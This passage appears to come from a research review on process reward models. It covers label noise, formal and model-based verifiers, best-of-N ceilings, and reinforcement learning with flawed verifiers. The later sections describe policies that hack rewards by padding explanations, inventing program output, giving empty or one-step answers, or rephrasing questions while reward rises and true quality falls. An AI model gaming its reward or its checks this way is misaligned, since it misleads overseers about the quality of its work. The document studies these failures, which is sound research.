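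The judge in this comparison gives a plus or minus without written reasoning, which makes it easier to beat. Sun and colleagues list a score of 52.2 for the same language model when it judges solutions by majority vote, while uPRM's four scores average about 48. Training recovered much of what the model could already do with more computation, with no sign that it went further.

The method also shows how scoring verdicts for consistency can reward errors. In early trials, the joint score could become very high when every solution in a batch got the same verdict, such as "no error" or "error in the first step", so the researchers had to add a penalty for batches dominated by these two verdicts. That failure was obvious enough to anticipate, but a consistent mistake about some piece of mathematics would also score well, and no penalty would detect it.

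### Gains that do not require cleaner labels

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* tested whether training on the most reliable labels gives the best student, as it should if clean labels were all that mattered. Its dataset has 565,000 solutions to problems that include images, with rollout labels from 16 continuations per step. Only 3.6% of the steps are labeled "incorrect". The researchers selected a quarter of the solutions in several ways, trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each selection, and measured F1 against human step labels on the VisualProcessBench benchmark.

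| Solutions used for training | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole dataset | 65.1 |
| A random quarter | 63.4 |
| The quarter with the most reliable "correct" labels | 62.8 |
| The quarter with the fewest successful continuations | 64.2 |
| A quarter favouring solutions with both correct and incorrect steps | 64.7 |
| A quarter chosen for both mixture and reliability | 65.5 |

Here a "correct" label counts as reliable if many of the continuations succeeded. The quarter of the data with the most reliable labels did worst. The quarter with the fewest successes did better than a random selection. Its labels were much noisier, but 12.6% of its steps were labeled "incorrect". For this dataset at least, seeing more errors seems to have mattered more than avoiding doubtful labels.

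The best selection used a score that combines the two:

(p(1 − p) + 0.05) × R

where p is the share of steps with the label "correct" and R is the average success rate from those steps. A solution with 80% correct steps and an average success rate of 0.75 scores (0.16 + 0.05) × 0.75, or about 0.16. A solution with no incorrect steps scores at most 0.05, however reliable its labels are. With this score, a tenth of the dataset was enough to match the whole.

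These differences are small, and chance could account for some of the gaps in the table. With another base model, training on a random 15% of the data gave a score 2.2 points lower than training on a random 10%. The most reliable quarter may also have done badly because its problems were too easy, since high success rates partly reflect easy problems. Still, the results matter for consensus filtering and SCAN, because both change the mix of solutions. A student could improve after filtering because the remaining data contain a better balance of errors, even if the filter removed correct and incorrect labels equally often.

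The same study also changed the labels while keeping every solution. F1 was 65.1 when a step needed one successful continuation to be labeled "correct", 64.3 when it needed two, and 63.0 when it needed three. With soft labels, F1 was 61.5. Zhang and colleagues had also found that stricter thresholds made their students worse in text-only mathematics. Changing doubtful positive labels to negative ones seems to do more harm than leaving them as they are.

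Sun and colleagues trained a better student on cruder labels. They replaced the step labels in Math-Shepherd's dataset, marking every step in a solution correct if the final answer was right and incorrect if it was wrong. When the answer is wrong, this mislabels every good step before the error. Yet their student reached an F1 of 53.0, compared with 28.9 for the same starting model trained on the dataset's original rollout labels.

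Their student gives each step three scores that add up to 1, for right, wrong and a neutral "buffer". If the label is "correct", the student gets credit for its "right" score, and the buffer score is added with a probability equal to that buffer score. With scores of 0.3 for right, 0.5 for buffer and 0.2 for wrong, the credit is 0.8 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The buffer gives the student an alternative to matching a label that doesn't fit the step. If the buffer score were always added, the student could put everything in the buffer and learn nothing.

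The last step has no buffer and counts three times as much as any other. On a fifth of the data, F1 was 28.5 with neither the buffer nor the extra weight, 34.3 with the buffer alone, and 49.1 with both. The last step usually states the answer, so the label Sun and colleagues gave it is more likely to be right than their other labels. Most of the gain therefore came from giving more weight to a label that was already fairly reliable.

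The results are too unstable to support precise conclusions. Raising the weight on the last step from three to five lowered F1 from 49.1 to 35.9, and increasing the data from 20% to 40% lowered it to 41.7. Sun and colleagues also chose the cut-off for rejecting a step, 0.9, by comparing scores on ProcessBench. A cut-off chosen on other data might have given a smaller advantage over the rollout labels. The experiment does show that a reward model's poor score can depend heavily on how training uses the labels, as well as on their accuracy.

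### Checks that language models cannot talk their way past

A repair that relies on a language model's judgement can leave that model's blind spots in the labels. FOVER (2025) avoids this by using two formal verification tools, Z3 and Isabelle, to label steps in formal logic problems and proofs, and then trains reward models on the labels. Within those domains, a language model's misunderstanding of mathematics cannot enter the labels. But most solutions are in ordinary language, so the reward model has to apply what it learned to steps the tools could not check. If it fails on those steps, the reason may be that the labels, though correct, covered a different kind of reasoning.

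DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a verifier that reads a whole proof in ordinary language, describes any flaws and gives a score. To label a new proof automatically, the developers run the verifier many times and use further runs to check whether the reported flaws are real. The proof gets the lowest score supported by enough confirmed reports, or full marks if no reported flaw is confirmed.

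Checking each reported flaw a second time removes many false alarms. Running the verifier many times also gives it more chances to detect an error that it catches only occasionally, which a majority vote would miss. But if every run misses the same error, there is no reported flaw to check, and the flawed proof gets full marks.

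## What happens when search or training relies on the flawed reward model

### A ceiling on best-of-N

Best-of-N selection is simple enough that a short calculation shows how much harm a flawed scorer can do. Suppose a language model solves a problem correctly with probability p, and a scorer marks each finished solution either right or wrong. The scorer accepts every correct solution, but it also accepts a share a of the wrong ones. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if we draw many solutions and choose one that the scorer accepts, the chance that it is correct tends to

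p / (p + (1 − p)a)

which is the share of correct solutions among the accepted ones. With p = 0.3, this ceiling is 0.46 if the scorer accepts half of the wrong solutions and 0.81 if it accepts a tenth of them. Drawing more solutions doesn't raise the ceiling, because the new ones contain right and wrong accepted solutions in the same proportion. Hard problems suffer most. If the language model is right only 5% of the time, a scorer that accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions has a ceiling of 0.34.

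False negatives alone only slow progress. Suppose the scorer never accepts a wrong solution but rejects half of the correct ones. If each draw is correct with probability p = 0.3, it has a 15% chance of producing an accepted solution, so 16 draws contain at least one 93% of the time. With a perfect scorer, the figure would be 99.7%, and more draws narrow the gap.

The theorem assumes independent draws, a very large N, a yes-or-no scorer and only one type of error at a time. If the scorer makes both types, false negatives lower the ceiling too. With p = 0.3 and a = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers it from 0.81 to 0.68, because the scorer accepts fewer correct solutions but just as many wrong ones.

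Real process reward models also give graded scores. As N, the number of sampled solutions, grows, the final choice depends on a smaller group of top-scoring solutions. *Checking the Checkers* cites a theoretical result that the best achievable accuracy then depends on how the scorer performs at its strictest cut-offs, which tests with few solutions cannot predict. A reward model that accepts many wrong steps at a cut-off of 0.5 could still have mostly correct solutions at the top of its ranking, or the reverse.

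Agrawal and colleagues use the theorem to argue that developers should reduce false positives first. They attribute these errors partly to training data that contains more correct steps than incorrect ones. They report that their reward model, trained to make fewer false positives, improved best-of-N accuracy by up to 33% and step-by-step search by up to 22%. The improvement is consistent with the theorem, but these figures are the largest gains they saw.

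For best-of-N, a blind spot is no worse than scattered errors at the same overall rate. On ten problems, each with p = 0.3, a scorer that accepts a tenth of all wrong solutions has a ceiling of 0.81 on every problem if its errors are spread evenly. If it instead accepts every wrong solution to one problem and none to the others, the ceiling is 1 on nine problems and 0.3 on the tenth, an average of 0.93.

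### From choosing solutions to training on scores

Unlike search, reinforcement learning changes the model that writes the solutions, which researchers call the policy. If the reward model gives a kind of wrong step a high score, the policy can learn to produce it more often, so an error that affected few solutions at first may eventually affect most of them.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate this with a common form of training that rewards high scores but penalizes the policy for moving away from the original model. Ideally, this training multiplies the original probability of each step by exp(r/β), where r is the step's score and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 makes it about 150 times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it would be with accurate scores. Underrating a correct step by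 0.5 has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. False positives are still worse, mainly because a policy that avoids one correct step can often find another, whereas an overrated wrong step draws it away from all the correct ones.

DeepSeek-R1 (2025) is the reasoning model that popularized training on automatically checked answers. Its developers chose rewards based on fixed rules because these are hard to hack, according to *Checking the Checkers*. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* also cites them for the concern that policies will exploit quirks in step scores.

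Most experiments on this question use answer checkers, unit tests or language model judges as the reward instead of reward models trained on step labels. Researchers can control or measure the errors of these verifiers, so it is easier to see what each kind of error does. The experiments don't show which of these errors a process reward model makes.

### A task where the true quality of reasoning is known

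Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action. A program can compute the quality of this reasoning exactly. Each case has ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and the program goes through the 124,416 possible cases to find which features determine each decision. An explanation scores well if it cites a full set of deciding features and few irrelevant ones.

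The researchers then used flawed verifiers as the reward while the exact program scored every response in the background. One flawed verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision. If three features settle it and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones, this verifier gives the explanation full marks. The true score, a harmonic mean of precision and completeness, is 0.55 because only three of the eight citations are relevant.

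After 150 training steps, this verifier's score was 0.940, while true quality had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The table gives results for every type of verifier, with two figures where the researchers did two runs.

| Verifier used as the reward | True quality after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
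| Checks completeness but ignores irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Checks the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Exact score with 5% noise | 0.821 |
| Exact score with 15% noise | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Exact score with 30% noise | 0.641 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Confuses some related features | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model judge | 0.865 |

The verifier that ignored the reasons soon gave every response full marks. The training algorithm compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average, so it learns nothing when all the scores are equal. This happened in 137 of the 150 training steps.

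Noise at 15% did nearly as much damage as the loophole that allowed padding, but it affected each of the ten features separately and so altered the apparent citations in about 80% of responses. The noise was also easier to notice, because the noisy verifier's score fell along with true quality. With padding, a developer who watched only the reward would have thought the result was a great success.

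The outdated verifier did no measurable harm, although its scores were much too low. It still ranked most responses in the right order, which is mostly what this kind of training relies on. The same explanation probably applies to the judge, which ranked the worse of two explanations higher only 9% of the time in a test before training. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single run. The judge also only had to read which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than deciding whether a mathematical step is correct.

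At the same rate of ranking errors, verifiers that overrated responses did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them. In the original experiment, the verifier that allowed padding lowered quality by an average of 0.218 compared with exact training. It also lowered quality in all ten further runs with different software and models, but by only 0.017 to 0.096. Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain the difference.

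### Random errors and errors that a policy can exploit

Random errors in the reward can do little harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short programs, with unit tests as the reward. They reversed every test result for a random share of the groups of attempts. The final score stayed within one point of the noise-free 89.0 at every rate they tried up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. Because they did only three to six runs per setting, the true loss at 20% could be nearly three points.

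Reversing a whole group's results reverses the training signal from that group. If this happens with probability e, the average signal is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e times the original. When e is 20%, 60% of the signal remains and still points in the right direction. Reversing the results of 10% of individual attempts did more harm, lowering the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, because it changes how attempts rank within their group.

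Plesner and colleagues point out that their policy never met a persistent blind spot, because they drew new errors each time it returned to a problem. They also replaced the unit tests with language model judges, whose mistakes are not random. The best score was 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in several ways, so the results don't show which of the smaller judge's errors caused the lower score.

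Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors by training two models on decimal arithmetic with deliberately faulty verifiers. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Systematic false negatives also mostly delayed it, even when the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, because the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

Systematic false positives were more dangerous. Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept any response that contained a chosen keyword. *Checking the Checkers* reports accuracies of 85.6% with an accurate verifier, 64.3% with one keyword and 0.6% with another. The first keyword usually appeared alongside sound reasoning, so training preserved most of the policy's ability but did not reward further improvement. The second led the policy to imitate a program and invent its output instead of doing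 the arithmetic.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, and accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up worse. Egashira and colleagues suggest that the one-sided errors taught the policy to systematically overestimate or underestimate. In general, the harm depended on how often the policy already showed the rewarded behaviour and whether that behaviour tended to accompany correct answers.

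Some systematic errors have little effect because the policy can't easily exploit them. In an experiment from *Checking the Checkers*, incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on new problems unchanged.

The sign slip before squaring may be a mild case of this kind. If a reward model gives the slip the same score as a correct subtraction, the reward doesn't push the policy toward the slip or away from it. Step quality should then stall rather than collapse. Serious damage requires wrong steps that score higher than what the policy would otherwise write.

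Arunkumar and colleagues report that Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) added random errors to training on grade-school problems and found false negatives more damaging than false positives. This seems to contradict the idea that false positives are worse. But because the errors were random, the policy could not learn to produce false positives, which is what makes them dangerous in the other studies. Nor could it learn to avoid false negatives, as the Qwen model did by switching to Chinese.

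This explains why false positives need not be worse when errors are random, but not why false negatives were worse. One possible reason is that language models get most grade-school problems right. If 90% of attempts are correct, a 20% rate of false negatives affects 18% of all attempts, while a 20% rate of false positives affects only 2%. On a task where most attempts fail, false positives would affect more attempts than false negatives at the same rate. That would fit another experiment in *Checking the Checkers*, on programming tasks where even noise-free training reached a score of only 20.8. With the same total error rate, training reached 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives. The two experiments differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a guess.

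*Checking the Checkers* reports that replacing correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors resemble those in rollout labels more closely than random errors do, because both reflect a model's weaknesses.

### When reward rises and quality falls

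In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) derive the conditions under which training reduces quality while reward keeps rising. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and a fifth of those are wrong, so 48% of all responses are correct. If training raises acceptance to 80% but half of the accepted responses are now wrong, only 40% of all responses are correct. Quality falls whenever the increase in the share of accepted responses that are wrong outweighs the growth in acceptance.

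In their simulations, the outcome depended on how many of the policy's accepted responses were wrong at the beginning. When 10% were wrong, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

They also trained a small Qwen model on a task where the verifier checked only the end of each answer. The verifier eventually accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. They had made the shortcut unusually easy by including a hint in each prompt and first training the model on examples that used the shortcut, so these figures illustrate how the failure works but not how large it usually is.

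Moya and colleagues also prove that training records alone cannot guarantee detection. Two situations can have identical records and differ only in which accepted responses are truly correct, as in Li and Cai's proof about students. A remedy therefore needs outside information. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted responses and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of responses were correct.

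The analysis assumes that the verifier stays fixed and never rejects a correct response, and that training follows the exact gradient. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern without those simplifications. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a language model to check each answer against written criteria. They trained one policy with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They used a panel of three more capable models as a reference.

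Before training, the weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and 10.3% of its verdicts were false positives. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of these in the first period and 65% in the last. With the strong verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. An error rate measured before training can therefore greatly understate how many of the later gains are false, because training reinforces whatever the verifier wrongly accepts.

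On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier was still improving when training ended. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar split in another study, in which judges with at most 81% accuracy left a policy worse than it was at the start, while judges with at least 92% accuracy improved it.

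The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these exploitable errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Both verifiers accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, treated unstated claims as stated, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They measured how much the policy's preferred wording changed when it could see the criteria. This change closely followed the panel's scores and peaked at about the same time. The finding doesn't contradict Moya and colleagues' proof, which rules out a guarantee for every possible set of true answers. In practice, a policy's existing knowledge can still give useful hints about which answers are right.

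Even the strong verifier did not ensure better answers overall. Judges who did not see the criteria preferred the original model's answers to the trained policy's, which had become less concise and less factually accurate. The criteria mostly rewarded completeness, and the harm came from what they left out, so more accurate verdicts would not have prevented it.

### Reward models that learned from step labels

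Fewer experiments have tested learned step scorers, but they show that policies can hack these too. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in the VeriGate experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71% to 31% when a process reward model supplied the main reward. Consulting the reward model only when every attempt at a problem had failed avoided the hacking. In another example, Setlur and colleagues' policies merely rephrased the question.

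A fixed reward model can also become less accurate as the policy trains. Its labels describe solutions from particular language models, and the policy's solutions gradually become less like those. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a fixed process reward model lost accuracy this way. Inaccurate scores late in training may therefore be due more to unfamiliar solutions than to wrong labels.

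*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* provides the strongest evidence against blaming the labels alone. It compares uPRM with a reward model that had the same base model and training solutions but learned from PRM800K's human labels. The paper uses each reward model to train three Qwen policies, with a reward close to the lowest step score in the response.

If label errors were the main cause of reward hacking, the reward model with human labels should have lasted longer. It failed sooner with every policy:

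| Policy | Reward model with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hacked within 50 iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hacked after several hundred iterations | No hacking in 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hacked after about 30 iterations | Hacked after about 100 iterations |

The policies trained with the human-labelled reward model ended up giving empty or nearly empty responses, which scored about 0.65. PRM800K consists of attempts to solve problems, so the reward model probably learned nothing about such responses from its labels. Correcting wrong labels in the dataset would not have fixed this.

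The policy that hacked uPRM wrote one correct opening step and stopped. In the researchers' examples, these responses scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Because the steps were correct, a perfect step checker would also have scored them highly. The problem was using the lowest step score as the reward, which gives a policy no credit for finishing the solution and lets it reduce the risk of a low-scoring step by writing less.

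But the labels still influenced how the policy hacked the reward. The researchers trained a third reward model by the same supervised method as the human-labelled one, but on labels from uPRM. With this model, the policy no longer gave empty responses, but it still hacked the reward by putting a whole solution into one long step. In this test, the type of hacking depended more on the labels than on the training method, even though the human labels were the more exploitable ones.

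Both reward models improved accuracy before hacking began. With the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 43.2% after training on final answers alone, 45.8% with the human-labelled reward model and 47.3% with uPRM. The 45.8% figure comes from the last version saved before hacking, so a developer would have to notice the hacking in time to get the same benefit.

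Adding final-answer checks for 10% of the training data did not reliably prevent hacking. With the human-labelled reward model and the smallest policy, hacking began earlier. Occasional accurate checks worked better in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Using an exact verifier at every tenth step was enough to restore progress when learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step.
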